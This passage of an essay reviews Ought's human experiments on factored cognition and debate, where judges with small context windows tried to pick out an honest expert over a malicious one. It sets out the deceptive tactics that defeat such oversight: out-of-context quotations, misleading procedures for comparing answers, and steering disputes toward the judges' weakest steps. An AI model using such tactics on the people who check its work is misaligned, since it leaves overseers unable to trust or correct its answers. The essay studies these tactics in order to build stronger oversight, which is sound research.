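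Stuhlmüller was reluctant to draw conclusions about factored cognition from the seven sessions, but wrote in Ought's December update that it seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Stuhlmüller was confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with somewhat more practice and more time per question. But they had needed practice on this kind of problem to get as far as they had, and the sessions had probably not reached "the hard core of factored cognition".

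That confidence was a forecast, and the few finished questions are weak evidence for or against it, given how often time ran out. Stuhlmüller later commented that the experiments had changed a lot from week to week, so the seven sessions were more like seven different pilots than one repeated experiment. Stuhlmüller thought that stopping to scale up any of the early versions would have been a mistake.

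Another of Stuhlmüller's comments, on the examples in the 2018 talk, makes it clearer what the hard core might be. Those examples divided particular problems into parts, for instance by estimating a quantity from its components. To go far beyond what the person at the top can do, the workers would have to use general methods for learning and reasoning with new concepts, which Stuhlmüller expected to be harder to get right. The SAT sessions didn't require this. Each participant could already read English and understood at once what a loan or a grudge is, so nobody had to break that understanding into steps.

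### What oracles save, and what they hide

To finish larger trees, Ought introduced oracles, participants with full information and no time limit who answer chosen subquestions directly. Oracles take the subquestions whose decomposition would teach the experimenters least and leave the rest to ordinary participants. A tree of depth 3 with three subquestions per question has 40 workspaces, including 13 in each of its three main branches. If an oracle answers the questions at the top of two branches, ordinary participants have 14 workspaces left, and their combined time falls from an hour to 21 minutes.

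The experimenters assume that a group could have answered those two questions piece by piece in the other 26 workspaces, but nobody has tried. If they are right, the oracle only saved 39 minutes of routine work. Otherwise, the experiment can produce a correct answer where the full tree would have produced a wrong one.

It's easy to misjudge which questions an oracle can safely answer. In the bakery example, "Summarise paragraph 3" seems simple enough to give to an oracle, but she has read the whole passage and knows that the main question is about Tom's loan. She will naturally mention who lent the money for the boat, which the ordinary worker left out. Her answer then removes the failure that the experiment should have detected, and she may not notice that she has helped. An experimenter could check for this by also giving a random sample of the oracle's questions to ordinary participants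 and comparing the answers.

Oracles don't show whether the overhead is a human limit or a structural one, because they let the experiment skip work that a full decomposition would still require. Ought next proposed letting an adversary choose which branches to expand. The adversary would win by finding a case where decomposition fails. A question that looked easy enough to give to an oracle would then escape inspection only if the adversary also thought it was easy. This setup, in which experts give answers and an opponent looks for weak ones, was already close to factored evaluation.

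## Judges choosing between an honest and a malicious expert

Starting in March 2019, Ought's participants judged answers from an honest and a malicious expert instead of producing their own. Seven months later, Ought had not yet shown that judges could reliably pick the honest expert, and one of its trees had run for over two months without reaching a decision.

### Why Ought moved to judging

Ought switched partly because of the size of the Mosaic trees. It also saw little point in rebuilding an answer from 15-minute contributions when an expert, such as a doctor or a machine learning system that had learned to do whole tasks, could already answer well. People could use such experts directly if they had some way to tell good answers from bad ones.

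The third reason concerned training. Factored generation gives a system examples to imitate, but no system imitates perfectly, and the examples don't show which of two imperfect attempts is better. Suppose a person answers, "Have the surgery if your eyesight is stable." The system might produce "Have the surgery if your eyesight is unstable" or "Go ahead, provided your prescription has stopped changing." The bad attempt differs from the person's answer by one word, while the good one shares hardly any words with it. Training therefore needs a way to score attempts by quality, which a judge who compares answers can provide.

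Ought's remaining reason was that checking a solution, such as one to a Sudoku puzzle, is often easier than finding it. It still expected that finished systems would probably combine factored generation and factored evaluation, or use something better than either.

### Is checking really easier?

Checking a finished Sudoku can clearly be split into self-contained subtasks. The grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, so it takes 27 checks of a few seconds each to show that every digit appears where it should, plus a glance to see that the solver kept the printed digits.

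Answers to most of the questions Ought cared about are harder to check than a Sudoku solution. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) compared problems like Sudoku to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check even if they are hard to find. But they pointed out that an answer can also have a flaw too subtle for the person checking it to notice. They proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, so that each could point out flaws in the other's arguments.

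A second expert helps the judge check claims that no single quotation can prove. One quotation is enough to show that a reviewer criticises the drumming, but to confirm that the reviewer *never* does, the judge would need the whole review. If that second claim is false, an opponent who has read the review can refute it with one quotation. If a capable opponent finds nothing, the claim is probably true.

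A claim like "on balance, the reviewer likes this album" is harder to check. The review may contain plenty of both praise and criticism, so no single quotation settles the matter. Someone has to weigh the whole review, which is most of the work of answering the question. Checking is easier than answering only if the experts can narrow their disagreement to something a judge can see. Irving and colleagues based their debate proposal on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

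### The rules of the game

In the June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller showed a version of the game that used Wikipedia articles. The experts had read about Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. The judge hadn't read the article and had to decide whether the plan could have worked. One expert blamed fundamental problems with the approach, and the other blamed opposition from military commanders.

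One line of questions led to *MythBusters*, a television programme whose presenters had built a small boat from the same material. A judge further down the tree had to decide whether the presenters had doubted it would work at full size. One expert quoted a passage about the material being bulletproof, and the other quoted the presenters' doubts about an aircraft carrier. These quotations made the choice easy, even for someone who knew nothing about the project.

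By October the game used album reviews from Pitchfork, a music website. The main question was what the reviewer thought of the album. Each expert read the whole review and proposed an answer, but the judge could read at most 650 characters, or about 110 words. The experts could lie about anything except quotations and where in the review they came from. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing an answer.

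Each question started a new round in which both experts answered and a different judge, under the same limits, decided which answer was honest. That judge could ask more questions, which went to other judges, until a judge felt able to choose without asking any. The chosen answer then went back to the judge who had asked the question.

Ought told the honest expert to be as accurate as possible and the malicious expert to write something plausible that anyone who had read the whole text would recognize as wrong. Stuhlmüller said that malicious experts earned a reward for fooling the judge, while Ought simply relied on honest experts to do the right thing.

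The malicious expert had other advantages too, according to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter. Ought used them to simulate a much stronger liar, because a reliable method has to withstand every deceptive strategy, including ones no human participant would think of. The advantages would have made a success more convincing, but they also make failures harder to interpret, since a judge who lost might have won a fairer game.

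### An invented round

In this invented example, two experts describe a review of singer Maren Holt's second album. The malicious expert says the reviewer is impressed and thinks Holt has found her own style, while the honest expert says the reviewer is disappointed and prefers her debut.

The judge can't tell which is right, so she asks, "Which of Holt's two albums does the reviewer prefer?" This question goes to a second judge, along with two new answers:

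- The malicious expert answers "The new one", and quotes "Holt has never sounded so sure of herself."
- The honest expert answers "The debut", and quotes "By the fifth song I wanted to hear the first album again."

Both quotations are real. The second judge suspects that one is missing context and asks a third judge, "Which sentence comes straight after 'Holt has never sounded so sure of herself'?" The honest expert answers, "Unfortunately, what she is sure of is the same four chords." The malicious expert gives a cheerful sentence from another paragraph. The third judge picks the honest answer at once, since nobody can lie about where a quotation comes from.

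The second judge now sees that the praise was sarcastic and chooses "The debut". The first judge gets that answer and correctly decides that the reviewer was disappointed. The group has used three judges and six expert answers, and no judge has read more than a few sentences of the review.

The outcome of the round depended on the second judge asking for the next sentence. If that judge had asked which quotation was longer, or hadn't asked anything, they would have had two real quotations supporting opposite answers and could only have guessed. Asking for the next sentence wouldn't have helped either if the reviewer had taken back the praise gradually over five paragraphs.

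### What Ought had found by October

These experiments were much larger than the Mosaic sessions. Ought reported that over 60 participants were working a total of more than 150 hours a week. That is about three times the hours the Mosaic groups worked in two months.

Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on these reading questions. Neither that update nor the next one, in January 2020, gives an overall success rate for the game. Without that rate, readers can't tell whether the judges were right 85% of the time, which would be promising but not good enough, or did no better than chance. Even a decent-looking score would mean little unless many games finished, because a judge who guesses, with a 50% chance of being right each time, has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 of 20 games right.

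In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah called the experiments distinct progress but thought they were too exploratory to support any big conclusions. Ought did report three lessons about why the game was difficult.

### Good questions did not emerge from play

Ought had hoped that participants would work out how to question the experts by trying to win. They found some interesting tactics, but many worked only with the particular rules or the Pitchfork reviews. For example, a judge might learn to ask for the last sentence of a review because critics often put their verdict there. That could win many games without teaching anyone how to evaluate advice about eye surgery. In 2022 Ought recalled that its findings from the experiments with people had seemed brittle and had depended heavily on assumptions about the task.

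Ought listed four strategies that it thought could lead to a better one, though none seemed sufficient alone. In Claim Validation, proposed by a participant named Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each answer into separate claims. The experts then provide evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. In the Holt example, "the reviewer is disappointed" and "the reviewer prefers the debut" would become two claims. Smaller claims are easier to check, but the judge still has to combine the results, and an answer can be misleading even if every part is true.

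Another participant, Liam Donovan, proposed Malicious Credences, in which the judge asks the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one, which parts are probably misleading, and what evidence would help most. The malicious expert can lie about the probabilities. Asking which parts are misleading is probably more useful, because each expert has read the review and may know exactly where the other's answer is weak.

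Paul Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that the judge should always ask what procedure to use to compare the answers, and then carry it out. This is similar to Stuhlmüller's earlier idea of asking how to approach a problem before trying to solve it. But the malicious expert can also suggest a procedure. For example, counting the favourable and unfavourable adjectives sounds fair to a judge who hasn't read the review and doesn't know that sarcasm will matter, but it would give the wrong answer for any sufficiently sarcastic review.

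The fourth strategy was Saunders's Factored Justification. It was close to an idea that Mati Roy, who helped Ought manage its contractors, called Factored Explanation. Both experts first write out a complete argument in a standard format, with claims supported by smaller claims, and the judges then check the two arguments. The judges no longer have to think of good questions, but they can see a flaw only if it appears in the written argument. Ought built its next experiment around arguments of this kind.

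Better participants would probably have helped find better strategies. The average participant worked only about two and a half hours a week, and Ought concluded that a few people needed to concentrate on strategies, preferably people who knew some probability and logic. Shah thought the difficulty showed how important it was to train the people who supervise AI systems. But inexperience can't be the whole explanation, because Ought said that its own employees had also found it hard to come up with good strategies.

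The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a later experiment that used stronger participants in a similar game. Researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Judges couldn't read the stories but could see verified quotations from them. They did significantly better when two debaters argued for opposite answers than when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was equally likely to be right or wrong.

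This suggests that competing experts can help a judge who hasn't read the text, at least when the experts argue well. It doesn't show that the judging can be split up, because the debaters didn't have to send each disputed point to a new judge who knew nothing about the rest of the argument. Ought could have separated these difficulties by having the same judges play with limits of 650 and 6,500 characters. If they had won reliably only with the larger limit, the small context would have been the main problem, and better debaters might not have fixed it.

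### Careful people still made mistakes

Skilled participants sometimes misread the question or the text and chose the wrong answer, so a malicious expert could win without a good strategy. In response, Ought looked into ensembling, which here meant giving the same subtask to several people and having them vote on the answer.

Better participants would make fewer of these mistakes, but Ought didn't think any amount of skill or training would remove them completely. Voting should help if one judge out of five overlooks the word "unfortunately", but not if all five see the same misleading quotation without the sentence after it. In that case, every judge may have reasoned well from what they saw, and the mistake comes from the context limit.

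### The tree that never finished

Trees of subquestions also grew large in factored evaluation. In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments for a tree with 42 subquestions. After more than two months, the judge at the top still hadn't chosen an answer.

It doesn't take a very deep tree to get 42 subquestions. If the top judge asks the maximum of six questions, and each of the next six judges also asks six, there are 6 + 36 = 42. One more layer would bring the total to 258. (Ought didn't describe the shape of the unfinished tree, which may have been deeper and less regular.)

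Most of the two months was probably waiting time, so the number of weeks looks like a human limit. If each assignment took ten minutes, 195 would take 32.5 hours, less than a quarter of the hours participants were working each week by October. But a judge who asks a question has to wait for two experts to answer it and for another judge to choose between them, and that judge may be waiting for someone else. Better scheduling would shorten these delays. Mosaic was also poorly suited to the new experiments because Ought had built it for factored generation, and work had begun on a more flexible replacement, Mosaic2.

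The working time is more worrying. One person could read an album review and say what the reviewer thought in about five minutes. At ten minutes per assignment, the decomposed work took 390 times as long, and it would have taken 78 times as long at two minutes per assignment. Better judges would have recognised sooner when they had enough evidence, which could have made whole branches unnecessary. But a skilled malicious expert can also keep finding new points to dispute, so improving everyone's skill wouldn't necessarily make the trees smaller.

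Ought's solution was Most Interesting Branch, a version of the game in which the two experts agree on a single path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else, instead of having a judge decide. With six questions per judge and three layers of questions, this reduces the number of judges from 259 to four, including the one at the top.

Irving and colleagues had given a reason to think one path might be enough. In the board game Go, the best opening move depends on an enormous number of possible continuations, but a single game between strong players provides evidence about which opening was better. Each player tries to steer the game towards the other's weaknesses, so a strong opponent will probably exploit a bad opening if it can be exploited. A game between two beginners provides much less evidence, because both may miss the mistake.

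The same condition applies to Ought's game. If the top judge picks the honest answer, we learn that four judges handled their path correctly. We can conclude that the other 255 would also have done so only if we assume that the experts chose the path where the judges were most likely to fail. In the Holt example, the experts might explore which album the reviewer preferred and yield on whether the reviewer recommended buying the new one. The game could then end correctly even if no judge could have settled the buying question. As with oracles, the experimenters also stop learning how much work the full tree would take.

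Better participants would make a real difference, because the value of the single path as evidence depends on how well the experts choose it. But even a very good honest expert might sometimes choose badly, because an expert can know that an argument is wrong without knowing which step to attack.

In October, Ought decided to have its staff design strategies instead of relying on the game to produce them. The staff would aim for methods that should also work outside reading comprehension, and test them one part at a time, starting with single-layer trees. Ought had also recruited ten academics to review its experiments.

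## Checking an argument one step at a time

In its last experiment with human participants, Ought dropped live questioning. Experts wrote a complete argument in advance, and each judge checked one step without seeing the rest. The judges could tell some good arguments from bad ones, but they disagreed so much that the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers.

William Saunders and five colleagues at Ought reported the experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The experts wrote the arguments in advance, which fixed the number of steps before judging began, and no judge had to wait for another. This avoided one problem with the album-review game, where a tree could run for two months without finishing.

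### Arguments about film reviews

For each argument, an expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure the claim was true or at least 90% sure it was false, and had to argue for the claim whether it was true or false. The argument was a claim tree, in which subclaims support the main claim and quotations from the review support each subclaim. Another expert who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step, perhaps by showing that a supporting quotation was out of context.

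Every tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the argument also had subclaims. Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim would be if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was. No judge saw more than about 600 characters of evidence, while a full review might have 5,000 characters.

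In an invented example, the claim is that a reviewer prefers a sequel to the original film. The subclaims are that she found the original slow, that she found the sequel gripping, and that she likes fast films. The argument has four steps, one from the subclaims to the claim and one from a quotation to each subclaim. If the quotation for the first subclaim is "Many people found the original slow," a careful judge will give that step a low rating, because the reviewer may not share that opinion. The whole claim is then rejected, because Ought accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

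Ought produced 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had at least four judgments for every step. Of their main claims, 24 were true and 25 false. The depth-2 versions had 207 steps, or 4.2 per tree. Participants made 2,722 judgments, including 1,552 at depth 2, or about 32 per tree. If each judgment took a minute, judging a depth-2 tree would take about half an hour, roughly nine times as long as the under four minutes one person needs to read the review. This doesn't count the experts' work.

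Judges who saw only the main claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. So if judges did better at the other depths, they had learned something from the arguments.

### Ten of the 24 true claims

Ought used three measures of success. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims that the judges classified correctly. Ought cared most about precision because it mainly wanted to avoid accepting false claims. For each depth, it looked for the way of combining judgments that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

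| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

(The figures for depths 0 and 1 include all 51 trees. The perfect precision at depth 0 comes from just two accepted claims.)

The judges got 34 of the 49 claims right, for an accuracy of 0.69. Someone who rejected every claim without reading anything would have got 25 right, for an accuracy of 0.51. With so few trees, the standard 95% intervals are wide: about 0.55 to 0.81 for accuracy, 0.24 to 0.61 for recall, and 0.62 to 0.98 for precision.

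Even those ranges are too generous, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. If you try enough ways of combining noisy judgments, one will look good. Depth 0 gives a rough idea of how much this can inflate the results. The judges at that depth knew nothing, yet the chosen setting got two more claims right than rejecting every claim would have. The gain was seven claims at depth 1 and nine at depth 2, so choosing the settings afterward probably doesn't explain all of it.

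The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters more for factored cognition, because at depth 1 nobody has divided the argument. A judge reads a few quotations and decides about the main claim directly. Depth 2 took about four times as many steps, and its judges accepted only one more true claim and one fewer false claim. Ought acknowledged that its results didn't show a significant difference between the two depths. So the experiment gives some evidence that people can judge claims from short quotations, but almost none that dividing the argument helps.

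### One harsh judge was enough

An average of 7.5 people judged each step at depth 2. To combine their estimates into a single verdict, Ought took a chosen percentile of them and passed the step if that value was above a threshold. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%.

When judges disagree, the choice of percentile and threshold can determine whether a step passes. Suppose five people rate a step at 15%, 60%, 70%, 85% and 90%. The step fails if Ought takes the 1st percentile (about 17%) and requires 29%. It passes if Ought takes the 25th percentile (60%) and requires 50%, but fails if Ought takes the median (70%) and requires 75%. Ought reported how the depth-2 trees did under these three settings, and the numbers of claims below are calculated from the rates it reported.

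| Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th, 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th, 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

All three rows use the same judgments. Someone who had committed beforehand to the median and a 75% threshold would have concluded that the method barely beats rejecting everything. Ought found that only a small part of the range of settings gave both high precision and high accuracy, and called the method brittle.

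The best settings at depth 2 used the 1st percentile, which with seven or eight judges is practically the lowest estimate. With a threshold of 23%, one judge could essentially veto a claim, which survived only if almost none of its 32 or so judgments fell below that number. If each judgment of a true claim independently had about a one in 37 chance of falling below 23%, 58% of the true claims would be lost. This rule is also harsher on steps that happened to get more judges, since each extra judge adds another chance of a low rating.

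Taking the lowest estimate worked better than taking the middle one because the judges leaned towards believing what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. The experts also thought their false claims were much more obviously false than the judges did. Averaging can't remove a bias that most of the group shares, but the lowest estimate sometimes came from the one person who had noticed the problem.

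Often, though, checking each step did not clearly expose a false claim. When Ought took the 25th percentile for each step, nine of the 25 trees with false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the 24 trees with true claims. A step that low is good evidence that the main claim is false, but the other 16 false claims had no such step.

### Small errors in long arguments

If a sound step passes with probability p, and the steps pass or fail independently, all n steps of a true claim's tree pass with probability p^n. With n = 4.2, a recall of 42% gives p ≈ 0.81, which means the checking wrongly failed only about one sound step in five. To accept 90% of true claims, p would have to be about 0.975, so the error rate on sound steps would have to fall from 19% to 2.5%.

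The steps may not have been independent. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives limits for any chain in which every step has to succeed. The chain can't be more reliable than its weakest step, and its failure rate can't exceed the sum of the steps' failure rates. For 4.2 equally reliable steps and a recall of 42%, these limits allow a per-step pass rate anywhere from 42% (if all the errors fall in the same trees) to 86% (if no tree has more than one). Some clustering is plausible, since one badly worded claim could confuse the judges of several steps, so the 81% is reasonable only as a working figure.

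Ought wanted to move on to much larger trees, and expected a depth-5 tree to reliably settle a wider range of claims than a depth-2 tree. The table shows what larger trees would require of the judges, assuming that each claim has 3.2 subclaims, as in the experiment, and that steps are independent.

| Depth | Steps | True claims accepted if each sound step passes 81% of the time | Pass rate needed to accept 90% |
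|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 42% | 97.5% |
| 3 | 14 | 5% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 47 | Less than 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 152 | Practically none | 99.93% |

The table doesn't account for one expected benefit of decomposition. Deeper trees are supposed to have simpler steps, and people should make fewer mistakes on simpler steps. But going from depth 2 to depth 3, the error rate would have to drop from 19% to about 6% just to keep recall at 42%. Whether simpler steps reduce errors enough to offset the added depth is the central empirical question about large trees, and an experiment that can't separate depth 1 from depth 2 can't answer it.

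Checking only one path, as in Most Interesting Branch, would help a lot because a path through a depth-5 tree has five steps instead of 152. Even with an average pass rate of 81% per step, a true claim would survive 36% of the time. But an opponent who chooses the path will look for the step where judges are most likely to make a mistake, so the average pass rate is too optimistic.

### When more judges help

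The usual remedy for unreliable judges is to consult a larger number of them. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, which *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states for an odd number of equally competent voters choosing between two options. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently, every added pair of voters makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

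Suppose that single judges recognise a sound step 81% of the time. A majority of five independent judges will then get it right about 95% of the time, and a majority of nine about 98%. Over 4.2 steps, recall rises from roughly 42% with single judges to 80% with panels of five and 94% with panels of nine. (Ought already had seven or eight judges per step, but its best settings gave the harshest of them a veto, which is good for precision and terrible for recall.)

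Suppose that a step rests on a misleading quotation, and that each judge has only a 40% chance of noticing. A majority of nine judges will be right about 27% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%, so adding judges makes the wrong answer more likely. Ought's data suggest that many steps supporting false claims were like this, since the average judge found them more likely true than false.

In most real cases, judges share some of their mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models each judgment as a combination of a part common to all judges and a part individual to each. If the two parts have equal weight and a single judge is right 81% of the time, even an infinitely large panel is wrong about 11% of the time. Over 4.2 steps, recall can't rise above roughly 62%, however many judges there are.

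Letting any one judge veto a step doesn't solve the problem. If seven judges each have an independent 60% chance of passing a bad step, all seven pass it only about 3% of the time. But if their errors come from misreading the same quotation in the same way, all seven could pass it 60% of the time.

Shared mistakes are common on very similar tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models decide whether one short text supports another, and found that their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. For people doing the same task, the figure was between four and six. People seem to make more varied mistakes than models, but they still share many.

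The wide disagreement among Ought's judges is mildly encouraging. If one person gives a text 20% and another gives it 90%, at least one of them has made an individual mistake, or they understood the question differently. Voting or clearer instructions could deal with that, but voting can't fix the judges' lean towards acceptance.

### Where the wrong verdicts came from

Ought also examined what caused the wrong verdicts, using the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. It discussed nine false positives, meaning false claims that the judges accepted, and 12 false negatives, meaning true claims that they rejected. (Its summary rates for that setting imply eight false positives rather than nine.) Errors often had several causes, so the numbers below add up to more than 21.

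| Cause | Trees |
|---|---|
| **False claims accepted (9)** | |
| Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 |
| Individual steps were too complex | 8 |
| Ambiguous or figurative evidence | 3 |
| The main claim was not necessarily false | 3 |
| Poorly chosen rebuttals | 2 |
| **True claims rejected (12)** | |
| Ambiguous or indirect evidence | 6 |
| Unclear whether the main claim was true | 5 |
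| The tree did not give clear enough evidence | 3 |
| Ambiguous or poorly defined claim | 3 |
| Overly specific subclaims | 3 |

Quite a few of these failures came from ordinary mistakes by the people who wrote the arguments. The judges rejected 12 true claims, and Ought thought that errors in writing the claims or choosing the quotations contributed substantially to eight of those rejections. In some other cases the supposed right answer was doubtful, so the judges may not have been wrong. Many of the failures reflect human limits, because having several people check each claim before anyone builds a tree would remove them.

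Missing evidence is a more interesting cause. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach a worldwide audience despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism and its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was actually excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims look convincing together, but none states that the excitement was about politics.

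The judges missed the gap, and the expert writing the rebuttals could not point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations. In the album game, an opponent could refute a claim that the reviewer *never* criticises the drumming by quoting one criticism. Here the expert needed to show that the argument had skipped a step, which could not be done by quoting a film review. Ought proposed allowing explanations in rebuttals, and a sentence like "they're excited about the art, not the politics" would probably have been enough. This looks like a human limit too, although someone would then have to check whether the explanation is true.

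### Context that is hard to quote

Another false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these words will naturally picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties. Someone who reads the whole review can tell, for example because one of the activists is a college graduate, but no short quotation makes this clear.

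Ought described the general pattern with probabilities. Given only the quotation, the claim is more than 60% likely. Given the whole review, it is less than 10% likely. A drop from 60% to 10% changes the odds from 3:2 in favour to 9:1 against, a factor of 13.5. If a single sentence does all of this, the opposing expert can quote it and win. But if five hints in different paragraphs contribute equally, each reduces the odds by a factor of only about 1.7. If the rebuttal has room for two of them, a perfectly rational judge will still think the claim is 35% likely, which is above the 23% threshold for a veto.

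The activists example is poor evidence that this kind of reasoning can't be split up, because each hint is a plain fact. If rebuttals could take the form of claims, the opposing expert could write "The activists are adults" and support it with five subclaims, each with its own quotation. A judge could read all five in a few seconds. The tree would need another layer, and the extra steps would introduce their own errors, but splitting the argument would lose nothing essential.

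A passage from another review is a better candidate for a structural limit. It describes Ruth, a decent woman who puts up with a series of small cruelties: a racist at the nursing home where she works, a man whose pickup truck belches smoke into the traffic, and a stranger in a bar who spoils a plot twist in her new book. No single sentence reveals much about the reviewer's opinion of the film, but the whole paragraph is clearly positive. Ought saw a similar problem when a reviewer spends two paragraphs describing what makes a film avant-garde without using the word.

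An expert could try the same remedy here, with subclaims such as "The reviewer sympathises with Ruth" and "The reviewer describes the scenes in loving detail". But critics can sympathise with a character in a film they dislike and describe a bad film in detail. The judge at the top would get a list of weak reasons and have to guess whether they add up to praise. The expert knows that they do, but only from having read the paragraph.

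Ought expected larger trees to help with cases like this. A larger context would certainly help here, since the paragraph is only about 750 characters long and any judge who could read all of it would get the point. The reasoning doesn't split well into pieces smaller than that paragraph, but it may not need to. The worry is about judgments whose smallest useful piece is an entire book or ten years of experience.

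We can get a rough count by going through the causes Ought gives for each tree. We count a cause as possibly structural if it involves ambiguous, figurative or indirect evidence, and as human otherwise.

| | False claims accepted | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human causes only | 6 | 5 |
| Both kinds of cause | 3 | 5 |
| Possibly structural causes only | 0 | 1 |
| No cause listed | 0 | 1 |

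Human mistakes contributed to 19 of the 21 errors, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to try again with better arguments. But that count depends heavily on how you classify complex steps. If a step can't be simplified without making the tree much larger, its complexity is arguably a structural cause, and five of the six false claims in the first row would move to a lower row. Ought hadn't tried any of its proposed fixes and said it couldn't be confident they would work.

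### Flaws that Ought found in its own experiment

Ought acknowledged the experiment's weaknesses. The same person wrote each claim and its supporting tree, and was told to pick claims that depth-2 trees support best. The writers were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose, and their claims stayed close to the text. These conditions probably made the task easier than judging claims from an outside source, which makes the modest scores a bit more disappointing.

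Ought also warned that untrained experts might be worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones. If so, the judges may partly have been detecting poorly made arguments, and experts who were better at defending false claims might have got more than one past them.

The comparison between depths also slightly favored depth 2, which still didn't clearly do better. A depth-1 judge saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations, while a depth-2 judge deciding about the main claim could see 400 characters of subclaims, though part of this was standard wording with no new information. Both also saw up to 200 characters of rebuttals.

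Many participants judged more than one step of the same tree, so they sometimes knew more than they were supposed to. Ought asked them to report when this happened, excluded the judgments they reported, and never showed anyone both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of a tree. Any extra knowledge that still affected the judgments would tend to make the method look better than it is, because a judge who remembers other parts of the argument isn't judging the step on its own.

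Ought had not fixed its settings or the number of judgments per step beforehand, and it changed the instructions slightly along the way. It suspected that the disagreement showed the task itself was unclear, and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. That seems a good idea because people agree about whether 7 × 8 = 56 is correct, so an experimenter could test the method before adding the difficulty of deciding what a critic meant by "brats".

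It would have been valuable for Ought to also show the complete depth-2 argument to another group of judges, much as the judge in Irving and colleagues' debate proposal sees the whole debate. If those judges had also scored 0.69, the problem would have been the arguments, and splitting them up would not have lowered the score. If they had scored 0.90, the splitting would have caused most of the errors.

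### How the experiments with people ended

Ought presented the experiment as a foundation for later ones that would use deeper trees and eventually whole collections of books, but none followed. It had stopped running these experiments by the time it published the results, and it went on to build Elicit for forecasters.

Ought announced $3.8 million in new donations in February 2020, so lack of money doesn't seem to have been the reason. At that point it still described its work as small in scale and mostly done with human experts. By October its emphasis had shifted to making good reasoning abundant, and it wrote that "human work is too expensive" for that. Forecasters already broke questions into parts for their own purposes, and software could learn from the steps they recorded.

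Readers who followed the research didn't necessarily learn what had happened. Evans (2020), one of the researchers, had linked to the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Around 2023 Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, asked in a comment whether the update was the final one. Dai found the experiments not very conclusive, noted that the promised follow-ups had never appeared, and wondered what that implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. More than two years later, Dai's comment was still the only one on the post.

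Ought had given a partial answer in its 2022 question-and-answer session, when it said it had been hard to tell a badly chosen task from a failed mechanism. In the early experiments, choosing the right task had felt to Ought about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. The possible tasks included reasoning about essays, SAT questions, film reviews and forecasts. Building a product helped, because real users brought their own tasks. Ought suspected that many alignment researchers underrate this problem.

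That explains why Ought changed course, but it leaves Dai's other question open. Ought didn't say the experiments showed that factored cognition was unworkable, and it kept using the idea in Elicit, which by then helped researchers review scientific papers. Elicit broke a question like "Was this a double-blind study?" into smaller ones, down to whether a given paragraph mentions a placebo.

When asked in 2022 whether anyone else was still working on factored cognition, Ought named individual researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind. Debate experiments, in which people judged short exchanges of arguments, had produced some negative results. Stuhlmüller wondered whether these results were intrinsic to supervising with a small context or depended on fairly accidental choices about how people could interact with the models.

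## What theory says about the limits of decomposition

Theory can answer part of Stuhlmüller's question about whether a small context is an intrinsic obstacle. Workers who each hold very little in mind can carry out any computation if someone already knows the procedure and time is unlimited. The serious arguments for a limit apply when the procedure is unknown or time is limited.

### Two worked examples were enough

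In late 2018 Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, built Affable, the successor to Patchwork. Like Patchwork, it could reuse people's earlier steps automatically. Elkins used the lambda calculus to see how far this reuse could go. The lambda calculus is a tiny programming language in which everything is a function, but it can express anything a computer can compute.

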